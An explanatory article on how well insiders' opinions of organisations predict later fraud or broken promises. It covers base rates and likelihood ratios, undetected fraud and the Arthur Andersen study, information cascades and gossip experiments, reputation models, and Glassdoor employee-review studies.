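# How well insider reputations predict later institutional misconduct

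## What it means for a reputation to predict misconduct

An insider reputation is the opinion of an organisation's conduct shared by people who work in it, with it or near it. Employees have such opinions of their employers, auditors of their clients, and suppliers of their customers. They share these opinions in conversation and private messages, and mostly keep them private. After a scandal, though, somebody usually says that everyone in the business knew. Researchers in accounting, finance and sociology have studied how accurate such claims are. The question also matters to people who work on the risks of advanced AI, because many of them know one another and hold firm opinions about which AI companies keep their word.

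Misconduct here means fraud, a breach of law or regulation, serious deception, or breaking an explicit public promise that the organisation had not openly withdrawn first. The definition excludes rude managers, low pay and dull work because insiders rarely distinguish these complaints from misconduct, and a firm can have a terrible reputation among its staff for reasons unrelated to honesty. Much of the numerical evidence concerns one narrow kind of misconduct, false accounting at listed American companies, because regulators and courts produce many records of it.

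### Knowing, foreseeing and adding to the public record

"Everyone knew" can mean several things. Insiders may *know* of misconduct under way, as when a bookkeeper sees invoices for goods that nobody shipped. They may *foresee* misconduct that hasn't begun, judging from the boss's character or the pressure of sales targets. Or their opinion may *add* to what a careful outsider could find in filings, lawsuits and newspapers. People regularly confuse these claims, but evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

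It is hard to tell whether insiders foresaw misconduct or already knew about it, because frauds often last for years and surface late. In one large set of American accounting frauds, which Walker (2021) re-examined in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning in the Detection of Accounting Fraud*, the typical case lasted two years and the longest tenth lasted four or more. Only 30% of the cases in the datasets behind *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) came to light in the year of the fraud. If insiders spoke badly of a firm in 2021, two years before a scandal broke, they may simply have seen false entries that began in 2020. To show foresight, one has to date the start of the misconduct and show that the opinion came first.

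Accounting researchers face the same ambiguity in their statistical models. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024), which sets out to forecast future misreporting, says that existing models "predominantly react to incidents of misreporting after they occur". The difference matters because knowledge of a fraud in progress is a reason to inspect the books, while a forecast would be a reason to withhold money or trust from people who have not yet done anything wrong. That is a much larger step to take on the basis of gossip.

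Insiders' opinions of a firm add something only if they improve on the predictions outsiders can make without them. Outsiders already have warning scores for accounting fraud, such as the F-Score, a formula that Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. It uses seven variables, most of them taken from a company's accounts. If insiders distrust exactly the firms with high F-Scores, their opinion may be accurate but adds nothing for someone who has the score. The proper test is to compare firms that look alike on the public record and see whether those with bad reputations later commit more misconduct.

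### How to score a reputation

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 firms commit fraud. Insiders speak badly of 60 of those 100 firms and of 180 of the 900 honest ones.

| | Commit fraud | Do not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reputation | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| No bad reputation | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all comparable organisations, whatever their reputation, that commit misconduct in a given period. In this case it is 10% (100 out of 1,000). The *hit rate* is the share of offenders that had a bad reputation, here 60% (60 out of 100). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-offenders that had a bad reputation, here 20% (180 out of 900).

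*Precision* is the share of firms with a bad name that are in fact fraudulent. In this example it is 60 out of 240, or 25%, so three out of four firms with a bad name are innocent. Readers can easily confuse this with the share of fraudulent firms that had a bad name, which is 60%. Of the 760 firms that nobody spoke against, 40 (5.3%) are fraudulent too.

The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 60% / 20% = 3. It measures how much a bad reputation should change the odds that a firm is fraudulent. Without the gossip, those odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is the same 25% probability calculated earlier. A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean that the gossip carries no information.

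The same gossip can be worth acting on in one setting and nearly useless in another because the base rates differ. Walker re-examined data in which the mark of fraud was an enforcement release, a notice of accounting misconduct from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These releases covered 964 of 146,045 firm-years (one firm observed for one year), a base rate of 0.7%. If insiders have the same skill as before, a likelihood ratio of 3, a bad reputation raises the odds of fraud from 7:993 to 21:993. Precision is then about 2%, because insiders with the same skill have far more honest firms to wrongly suspect.

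Reputations also come in degrees, and models usually produce a score. Researchers often evaluate such rankings by their *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen offender ranks above a randomly chosen non-offender, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. A yes-or-no reputation has an AUC too. If we draw one fraudulent and one honest firm at random from the table, only the fraudulent firm has a bad reputation in 48% of pairs, only the honest firm does in 8%, and the two are tied in the remaining 44%. The AUC is therefore 48% plus half of 44%, or 70%.

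In 2020, Yang Bao and four co-authors published a well-known machine-learning model that detected accounting fraud with an AUC of 72.5%. Rumours that accuse three honest firms for every crooked one can score about the same, so a source can have a respectable AUC even when most of its accusations are wrong.

The later history of that model shows why prediction needs an *out-of-sample test*, meaning a test on cases not used to build the model. Bao and colleagues trained their model on earlier years and tested it on 2003 to 2008. For each test year, they took the 1% of firms with the highest scores and counted how many had an enforcement release. A long fraud could span both the training and test years, and the model could then "predict" a fraud it had already been trained on, so they wrote a rule to remove such cases from the training data. But 17 of the 413 cases had two different identification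 numbers, one on each side of a gap in the data, and the rule missed some of the overlap. One of the 17 was the case of the car-parts maker Delphi, which ran from 2000 to 2004. When Walker restored the original numbers, correct identifications fell from 16 to 9 and precision fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, slightly below the 2.6% achieved by an older and much simpler model.

Bao and colleagues then published a correction with slightly different counts. Gow (2022) points out in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* that the AUC barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.3%, while the number of frauds in the top 1% fell from 16 to 10. AUC averages over the whole ranking, but an investigator who can check only a few dozen firms cares only about the top.

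When people are asked after a scandal what they had thought of the firm, knowing the outcome influences their answers. An opinion can therefore pass an out-of-sample test only if somebody wrote it down, or otherwise fixed it, before the facts came out.

How precise a warning needs to be depends on how it will be used. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (2021), a comparison of seven fraud models, found that even the best produce more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they catch. All seven were too costly for auditors, but several made sense for regulators, who can open only so many investigations and whose inquiries do fairly little harm to a wrongly suspected firm. A false alarm does even less harm if it only leads someone to ask a few more questions in private, but not if it leads to a public accusation.

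### Fraud that nobody finds

The table of 1,000 firms lists every fraud, but real studies have records only of the frauds that somebody caught. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) therefore treats firms without a confirmed fraud as unlabelled rather than honest, since they may never have been audited or the audit may have missed something. Some of the "false alarms" in any study of reputation are likely to be correct accusations that nobody proved.

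Records of detected fraud alone don't show how many frauds stay hidden. The share of firms caught in fraud equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of detection, and only the share caught is visible. A caught rate of 3% could mean that 3% of firms cheat and all of them are caught, or that 30% cheat and a tenth of those are caught.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, to get round this. Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all its clients fell under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine them closely, and journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) searched them for similar frauds. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former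 Andersen clients with 2,404 other large firms. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have influenced the decision to start them.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been as likely to commit fraud as other firms before the scrutiny that followed Enron, and that this scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both assumptions hold, the share of former Andersen clients caught committing fraud equals the true fraud rate across all firms. Dividing the share caught at other firms by that rate gives the chance that a fraud is detected in normal times.

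The estimated detection rate varied with the measure of fraud: 0.29 for securities frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounting restatements beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general (as shown by shareholder lawsuits) and 0.52 for enforcement releases. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most because a wary new auditor is best placed to find those kinds of misconduct, and has little chance of noticing something like an undisclosed price-fixing deal. Pooling those two measures gives a rate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), or about one fraud in three.

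Shareholder lawsuits exposed alleged securities fraud at about 3.4% of large firms in an average year between 1998 and 2005. Dividing that rate by 0.33, the estimated share of fraud that is exposed, gives a total rate of roughly 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

There is decent evidence for the assumption that Andersen's clients were ordinary firms, despite the auditor's reputation today. Between 1998 and 2000, enforcement releases involved 3.5% of Andersen clients and 4.6% of other firms, and securities lawsuits involved 7.0% and 8.5%. Restatements were more common among Andersen clients (16.4% against 13.7%), but chance could explain the gap. The assumption of perfect detection is surely false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, normal detection is even lower than the estimated third, and fraud is more common than the estimated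 10%. The numbers of cases are small (only 21 auditor-exposed frauds), and the companies settled these cases out of court, so "fraud" throughout means alleged fraud with no proof of intent. The data also predate most of the reforms that followed Enron.

Other methods mostly give higher figures. Earlier research put the true rate between 10% and 18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) presents a model built from enforcement actions, with an out-of-sample AUC of 78%, which implies that 22.3% of listed firms misreport. These studies cover different firms and offences, so they do not exactly contradict one another. But the base rate of what is called "fraud" ranges from 0.7% of firm-years in enforcement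 releases to more than a fifth of firms in a model of what those releases miss, so any statement about how well a reputation predicts fraud depends on which base rate it uses.

### When suspicion itself exposes fraud

Undetected frauds would distort the comparison little if frauds were equally likely to surface whatever the firm's reputation. Suppose a third of all frauds surface in the earlier example of 1,000 firms. Among the 240 firms with a bad name, 20 of the 60 frauds come out, a rate of 8.3%. Among the other 760 firms, about 13 of the 40 do, a rate of 1.8%. Each rate is only a third of the true rate, but the first is still 4.75 times the second, as it would be if every fraud were visible.

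Now suppose people look harder at firms they distrust. Journalists call former staff, auditors ask for more documents, and detection among firms with bad reputations doubles to two thirds. Forty of the 60 frauds are now detected, and the visible rate rises to 16.7%, even though what the insiders knew and which firms were cheating have not changed.

| | Every fraud visible | A third surfaces in both groups | Suspicion doubles detection |
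|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fraud, bad reputation | 25% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Visible fraud, other firms | 5.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| Apparent hit rate | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Apparent likelihood ratio | 3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The ratio of the two rates, which people tend to quote ("firms with a bad name were so many times as likely to be caught"), now makes the reputation look twice as informative as it is. The likelihood ratio changes less, rising from 2.6 to 3.6. The 2.6 applies when a third of frauds surface in both groups, and it is a little below the true value of 3 because undetected frauds are counted as honest firms. How badly this bias can mislead therefore depends on which measure a study reports.

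A worthless reputation can appear to predict misconduct in the same way. If insiders picked their 240 suspects at random, the group would include about 24 of the 100 frauds. If suspicion doubles the chance of detection, 16 of those 24 would be exposed. That is 6.7% of the suspects, compared with 3.3% of everyone else, so the randomly chosen suspects would appear twice as likely to commit fraud.

This is more or less what happened to Andersen's clients. On the evidence from 1998 to 2000, they were no more fraudulent than other firms. But after the Enron scandal brought them under scrutiny, their old frauds came to light between 1.9 and 3.4 times as often as those of other companies, depending on the measure. "Audited by Andersen" would have looked like a good predictor of fraud to anyone who checked it against the scandals of 2002 and 2003. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison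 for frauds that surfaced from 2004 to 2006, the gap was no longer distinguishable from chance. They concluded that the scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and had not just exposed them sooner.

Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for records like these, in which the outcomes on file depend on earlier human decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) retells the standard example from bail decisions, in which a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that person would have done if released. The usual correction for hidden fraud does not help much here. The Bayesian model of unlabelled firms, for instance, assumes that every fraud has the same chance of escaping the record, but suspicion changes that chance. A clean test would need equal scrutiny of trusted and distrusted firms, which scandals do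 not provide but random audits could.

Suspicion can also prevent misconduct. A firm that hears what people say about it may change its behavior before it does anything wrong, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. The Andersen study avoids this problem because it counts only frauds already under way when the scrutiny began, but most studies of reputation have no such cut-off date.

Detection varies over time as well as between firms, and it can change quickly. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC began 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the year to September 2026, down 71% from 56 the year before and the lowest count since the series began in 2010. Accounting and auditing actions had already dropped from 31 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against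 Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall to Multiyear Lows in 2025*. The SEC (2026) still listed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in its annual results, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, maintains that counts are not the most telling measure of success.

Corporate fraud itself is unlikely to have fallen by 71% in a year. If detection in the invented example dropped by that much, only about 2.4% of the firms with a bad reputation would ever be exposed, instead of 8.3%. A researcher working from enforcement records alone would think insiders were wrong about almost all of them, even though the same 60 firms were still cheating.

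## Models and experiments on how shared opinions form and fail

If 20 people in a business distrust a firm, their shared opinion is much better evidence than one person's hunch, provided each of them judged the firm from their own dealings with it. Often they haven't, and several may have heard the same story from the same former manager. If that manager was wrong, they are all wrong in the same direction.

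### Counting independent opinions

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ (rho), between people's errors. At ρ = 0, one person's mistake says nothing about anyone else's. At ρ = 1, everybody makes the same mistake. Suppose that n people each rate a firm's honesty, that every rating has the same error variance σ² (the average squared distance from the truth), and that every pair of people has the same correlation. The average of their ratings then has an error variance of

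σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent ratings would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.3, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing 20 by 6.7 gives almost exactly 3, so the 20 people count as about three independent people.

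| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation ρ is 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent people, and the 21st person adds only about 0.015 of an independent opinion. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind and found that the value of consulting more sources can fall very quickly.

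The formula is only a rough guide to gossip, which rarely comes as numerical ratings, and nobody knows ρ for a real rumour. Estimating it would require the same people's past opinions of many firms and the truth about each firm. Agreement alone does not reveal ρ, because ρ concerns errors and people can also agree because they are right. For example, twenty accountants who each found a false invoice agree because the invoice is false. It helps to ask people how they formed their opinion, and to count the separate sources instead of the people.

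### How a cascade starts

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which sensible people copy the visible opinion of those who came before and set aside what they know themselves. In such an *information cascade*, others learn almost nothing from each person's opinion.

In a simple model, a firm is equally likely to be crooked or honest. Each insider has one private impression of it, which is right two times in three. They give their verdicts in turn, each hearing the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

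1. The first insider has only her own impression. It is bad, so she calls the firm crooked.
2. The second can work out her impression from her verdict. His own is also bad, and he agrees with her. (If it had been good, the two impressions would have cancelled out, and in this version of the model he would have gone with his own.)
3. The third has a good impression, but the two verdicts she has heard reveal two bad ones. Two against one leaves a probability of two thirds that the firm is crooked, so she says that it is.
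4. The fourth knows that the third would have said "crooked" whatever her impression was. Her verdict therefore tells him nothing, which puts him in the position she was in, and he says "crooked" as well. So does everyone after him.

After 20 verdicts, everyone in the business agrees, but their agreement is based on only two impressions. Each bad impression doubles the odds against the firm, so those odds are 4 to 1. If all 20 had formed bad impressions independently, the odds would be about a million to one.

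Cascades can also settle on the wrong answer. If the firm is honest, the first two insiders have a 1/9 chance of both forming bad impressions and a 4/9 chance of both forming good ones. If they disagree, the next pair starts afresh. A cascade therefore condemns an honest firm one time in five. If 21 insiders had instead written down their impressions before hearing anybody else's, the majority would have been wrong only about 6% of the time. The cascade's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, however many people repeat it.

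The example assumes that half of all firms are crooked. At a more realistic rate, such as 10%, one bad impression raises the odds that a firm is crooked only from 1:9 to 2:9. Whatever her impression, the first insider thinks the firm is probably honest and says so. The second therefore learns nothing from her and says the same, as does every later insider. It would take four bad impressions, giving odds of 16:9, to make the firm more likely crooked than honest, but each insider knows only her own. A firm can thus keep a good reputation among insiders who privately have doubts about it. This result depends on insiders sharing only their verdicts, because no cascade could start if they shared what they had seen.

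Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light, and picked one at random. Six participants in turn drew a ball, looked at it in private, put it back and announced which urn they thought it came from. A correct guess earned $2. The balls drawn made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. Some of these cascades led participants to choose the wrong urn.

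Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether participants weighed the evidence as cascade theory assumes, and found little sign that they did. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better. If people outside the laboratory also follow their own impressions, their judgments carry more information than the theory allows. In laboratory experiments with much longer sequences of participants, cascades tended to break because someone with a contrary private signal eventually went against the earlier choices, and the group often switched from the wrong answer to the right one.

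In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded participants for matching the reports of others. They saw substantial cascades. The added version is probably closer to professional life, where someone who defends a firm everybody despises, or attacks one everybody admires, may lose friendships and job offers.

### Hearing other people's estimates

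Cascades are an extreme case, in which people see only others' yes-or-no choices. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a milder influence in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students at a Zurich university in groups of 12 and asked six questions with numerical answers, such as how many murders the Swiss police registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times. The students learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on another two, and saw everybody's answers on the last two. They were paid only for being close to the truth, so they gained nothing by agreeing.

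When the students could see others' answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues ranked each group's 12 estimates and scored the group from 6, if the truth lay between the two middle estimates, down to 0, if it lay outside the range. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that did not, even though their members grew more confident.

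According to an identity in the same paper, a group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the variance shrinks while the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must have shrunk too. Listening to others therefore made the individual students more accurate on average. But an outsider who polls the group afterwards is misled if they take 12 similar answers for 12 separate confirmations. Similarly, a crowd of forecasters made a low estimate of risk for the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed in 2022. Close agreement on such an estimate is reassuring only to the extent that the forecasters worked separately.

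The result is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because whether the crowd was wise to begin with depends on how its answers are averaged. On the question about murders, the ordinary average of the first answers was 838 and the geometric mean (which damps very large guesses) was 174, against a true figure of 198. Across all the questions, the geometric mean beat an individual student's first answer 77% of the time, while the ordinary average did so only 21% of the time. The group's error even fell slightly when students saw the ordinary average, because it was high enough to pull their mostly low guesses up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues also report less harm on easier questions.

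*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment, and concludes that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd was at the start. If so, talk among insiders should do the most damage to their shared opinion when they began with good, varied, first-hand knowledge, and could well improve it when most of them knew nothing and a few knew a lot.

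### Gossip against what people can see

These experiments concern facts about the world, but others have looked at gossip about how people behave. *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008) built on a game the same group had published the year before.

In the earlier game, 126 biology students in groups of nine repeatedly decided whether to give €1.25 to another player, who would then receive €2. The recipient could not return the favour, so the only reason to give, apart from kindness, was to earn a good reputation. Sometimes students read a player's record of past decisions and wrote a comment of up to 50 characters about it. Players later read these comments before deciding whether to give to that person.

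In some rounds, the experimenters showed students six of a player's actual decisions and added a flattering or hostile comment of their own. They told the students that the comment was about those same decisions, so it contained no new information. Of the students, 62% gave money when they saw the decisions alone, 75% when the comment was flattering, and 50% when it was hostile. Some 44% of the students made different decisions in these two rounds. In other rounds, students saw a comment about a player and a second comment on whether the gossiper was a nice person. The second comment made no significant difference.

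In ordinary life, a comment usually comes from someone who has seen more than the listener, so deferring to it is reasonable. People may carry that habit into settings where it no longer makes sense. An insider who has dealt with a firm and also heard gossip about it probably doesn't separate her own experience from the gossip, so her opinion of the firm may partly be other people's.

The gossip was fairly accurate. In the 2008 game, which had 132 players, each additional generous decision in a player's record raised the rating of the resulting comment by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The writer's rating accounted for only a fifth of the variation in readers' ratings, so readers did not always take a comment the way its writer meant it.

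Sommerfeld and colleagues then compared how closely people's giving followed the recipient's past generosity when givers saw the recipient's record, one comment about it, or three comments by different people. Past generosity accounted for 46% of the variation in giving with the record, 61% with one comment and 98% with three. The 98% overstates how closely individual decisions followed past generosity, because it comes from a line fitted to six group averages, and individual decisions are far noisier. Still, three people's comments seem to have guided givers at least as well as the record did.

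One dissenting comment had little effect. When two comments were hostile and one was friendly, 32% gave money, compared with 71% when two were friendly and one was hostile. Following the majority worked well in this game because the three real writers had each examined the record on their own. It would work badly if all three had heard the same story, and readers couldn't tell whether the comments were independent. Even when all three comments were hostile, about half of the small group who read them gave money, which Sommerfeld and colleagues attributed to a reluctance to believe that anyone could be that bad.

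The largest difference between this game and a real industry is that the gossipers had nothing to gain by lying. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* explains that gossip can support cooperation only if it carries real information. A rival, a dismissed employee or a short seller may want to damage a firm's reputation whether or not the firm deserves it, and its staff and investors may want to protect it. Listeners make some allowance for these motives. In *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, Hess and Hagen (2006) found that people believed gossip less when the gossiper was competing with the target or when they could think of an innocent explanation, and more when it was repeated. Believing repeated gossip is sensible if the people repeating it have checked it themselves, but in a cascade people repeat it without checking.

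### When a good name stops restraining a firm

Even an accurate opinion of how a firm has behaved may be a poor guide to what it will do next. Economists have a simple model for this. Suppose that being trusted is worth v a year to an organisation, and that breaking its word would bring a one-off gain of g and destroy that trust for good. A payment next year counts for a fraction δ (delta) of the same payment today, one in two years for δ², and so on. Breaking its word therefore costs the organisation

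δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

and it keeps its word as long as g is smaller than this. With v = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9/0.1 = 90.

A firm in this position will not cheat to gain 50. It may keep its word for 20 years, and everyone who deals with it will honestly call it trustworthy. Then the business grows, or a rival threatens to overtake it, and cheating becomes worth 200. The firm now breaks its word, although neither its character nor its management has changed. A firm that would never cheat, however large the gain, would have had the same record for those 20 years. The clean record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two kinds of firm, and nobody can tell from it which kind this firm is once g is 200.

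The limit can also change while g stays the same. If the firm may go bankrupt next year, the future counts for less, and at δ = 0.5 the limit is only 10. Secrecy also lowers the limit. In the earlier estimate by Dyck and colleagues, about one corporate fraud in three comes to light. If a breach destroys the firm's reputation only a third of the time, the expected loss falls from 90 to 30, and a gain of 50 becomes tempting.

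The model treats an organisation as a single calculating decision-maker, which real organisations are not. A manager who plans to leave in two years has a lower δ than the firm does, and may collect a bonus out of g while others bear the loss of v. Real customers also sometimes forgive. Still, the model suggests that the most valuable insider opinions come from people who know something about the quantities that will govern the firm's next decision, such as that it is short of cash or that a single contract now decides the chief executive's pay. An insider who says "They have always been straight with us" is describing how the firm behaved under the old g.

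In this simple version, everyone notices a breach at once. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies what happens when they don't. A long-lived player, say a firm, faces a succession of customers who each deal with it once. The firm is one of two types, fixed at the start. A committed firm always does careful work, while a normal firm does whatever is most profitable over time and would cut corners if it had no reputation to protect. Customers see only a public signal of the work, such as a review, and never the work itself.

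The theorem also assumes that good and bad reviews can each follow either careful or careless work, so a bad review never proves the work was careless. With enough reviews, though, customers could tell the two apart. Customers also have a single best response to a firm they believe is committed, and a normal firm would not choose careful work in a one-off deal with customers who respond that way. Under these conditions, if the firm is in fact normal, customers' belief that it is committed falls to zero in the long run, with probability one, in every equilibrium.

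Cripps and colleagues argue by contradiction that customers cannot stay unsure of a firm's type for ever. If they did, they would have seen countless reviews, and could still be unsure only if both types produced the same reviews. A normal firm would therefore have to work as carefully as a committed one. Customers would then respond as they do to a committed firm, and hardly any single review could change their minds. But the normal firm would then do better by cutting corners, so it would not work as carefully as a committed one.

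In an invented example, careful work earns a good review 90% of the time and careless work 80% of the time. Customers are 99% sure that the firm is committed, and they expect a normal firm to do careless work every time. A bad review is twice as likely after careless work, so one bad review cuts the odds from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and customers are still 98% sure. A single lapse therefore does the firm almost no harm. If the firm is careless every time, however, customers will typically be down to even odds after about a hundred deals.

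Trusted firms thus have the most room for small lapses that nobody can prove. A good name can still be useful under the theorem, because a patient firm may behave well for a very long time and the theorem doesn't specify when that will end. The theorem also fails if every breach is visible and the committed type always does the same thing. A single breach then shows that the firm is not the committed type, and fear of that can keep it honest indefinitely. A promise to publish a document by a certain day should therefore bind a firm better than a promise to take care.

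The original theorem covers public reputations, in which the firm knows what its customers think of it. A follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), extends it to private reputations, which are closer to what insiders tell each other. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about what type of firm it is. A change of owner or chief executive would do that, but people who knew the firm well under the old management may then know much less about the new management.

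## What employee reviews reveal before a scandal

Most insider talk from before a scandal leaves no written record, but Glassdoor, an American website for job seekers, is a large exception. Employees have posted millions of anonymous reviews of their employers there since 2008. Each review has a date, an overall rating from one to five stars, further star ratings for things like senior management, benefits, and "culture and values", and short comments on the employer's pros and cons, with advice to management. Because the reviews are dated, researchers can see what staff thought in the years before a scandal.

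Glassdoor usually lets people read other reviews in full only after they have contributed something, so many reviewers write before they know what strangers at the same firm have written. That should make their errors less alike than those in a chain of gossip, although colleagues still talk at work. *The Wisdom of Electronic Employee Crowds* (Gimpl, 2025) surveys 70 studies of employee reviews, 64 of which used or cited Glassdoor data. Much of this research is about profits, share prices and job satisfaction, but three studies look closely at whether reviews warn of misconduct.

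### Enforcement releases as a measure of fraud

Two of the three studies identify fraud from enforcement releases, which the SEC has published since 1982, during or at the end of an investigation into a company, an auditor or an executive. The releases give the period of the misconduct as well as the date of publication, so a researcher can separate reviews written while the accounts were false from those written earlier or after the news broke.

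The drawback is that there are so few releases. Zhou and Makridis (2019), in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, counted those published up to September 2016 by the year of the misconduct. They found 145 cases for 2001, 33 for 2009 and only 5 for 2013. Some of that decline must be because the SEC had had little time to investigate the later years. But the reviews only begin in 2008, so researchers have a huge number of reviews and very few confirmed frauds to compare them with. The releases also omit undetected frauds, and a simple count gives minor and major cases equal weight.

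### Low ratings and false accounts

Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017), in *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, matched 1,112,476 employee ratings from 2008 to 2015 with the accounts of listed companies. They expected managers who cannot reach their targets to pressure their staff first, which makes the staff unhappy, and to falsify the accounts if that fails. If so, low ratings and fraud should occur together.

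The study's sample consists of 14,282 firm-years from 3,983 firms, according to its description of the data. Its introduction instead refers to 14,282 public firms, as does *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017), a summary that the study's authors wrote for CLS Blue Sky Blog, a law-school blog.

Ji and colleagues averaged each firm's ratings for each year and asked whether firms with lower averages were more likely to be committing a fraud that later drew an enforcement release. Their logistic regression controlled for industry, year and twelve other characteristics, including the firm's size, its recent share returns and the growth in its customers' unpaid bills. The coefficient on the overall rating was −0.349, which means that each extra star multiplies the odds of fraud by e^−0.349, or about 0.71. A firm with two stars would have about twice the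 odds of an otherwise similar firm with four.

Few firms are that far apart, though. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.79 stars, and a firm one standard deviation below the average had about 1.3 times the average firm's odds of fraud. That is a weaker signal than the likelihood ratio of 3 in the earlier invented example.

The result also comes from very few frauds. The yes-or-no variable for fraud has a standard deviation of 0.024. When a small share p of cases are "yes", the standard deviation is close to √p, so p is about 0.024², or 0.00058. That means roughly eight of the 14,282 firm-years involved fraud. At this base rate, a rating one standard deviation below the average raises the chance of fraud from about 5.6 in 10,000 to 7.4 in 10,000. With so few cases, one or two different decisions by the SEC could have changed the result noticeably. Ji and colleagues also report that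 the link is stronger at firms with fewer independent directors (a coefficient of −0.70, against −0.13 at other firms), but each of these groups can include only a handful of frauds.

The study repeated the test with shareholder lawsuits, which occurred in 2.5% of firm-years, or around 360 of them. That many cases should make the estimate much steadier, but the effect nearly disappears. A rating one star lower was associated with about 4% higher odds of a lawsuit (coefficient −0.037). Before adjustment for other characteristics, the correlation between ratings and lawsuits was 0.01, meaning that higher-rated firms were sued very slightly more often. Lawsuits are a noisier measure of fraud, since shareholders sometimes sue honest firms, and the study dates them by the year of filing instead of the year of the offence. Both problems would hide part of a real effect, but they also make it hard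 to treat the lawsuit result as strong confirmation.

To check whether bad ratings come before fraud, Ji and colleagues tested ratings from three different years. Ratings from the year before a fraud year predicted fraud (−0.320), as did ratings from the same year (−0.414 in this version of the model), but ratings from the year after did not. However, some of the ratings from the year before may come from people working at a company where the fraud had already begun, because frauds typically last two years, and the year before the second year of a fraud is its first.

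A firm's average rating was also often based on very few reviews. Half of the firm-years in 2008 had three reviews or fewer, and a quarter had only one. By 2015 the median had risen to 11 reviews.

Ji and colleagues also note that unhappy employees may be more likely to report their employer, so low ratings could predict which frauds get caught rather than which firms commit fraud. They cannot distinguish between the two with their data.

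### What people at headquarters noticed

Zhou and Makridis tested whether a firm's ratings fall while it is committing misconduct. They compared reviews from the misconduct years with other reviews of the same firm, and controlled for the reviewer's age, sex, education and length of service. The main sample had about 130,000 reviews from 2008 to 2016.

Overall ratings were 0.20 standard deviations lower during the misconduct. If ratings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. After the misconduct became public, ratings were 0.32 standard deviations lower than before the announcement. So employees overall reacted more to the news than to whatever they had seen at work.

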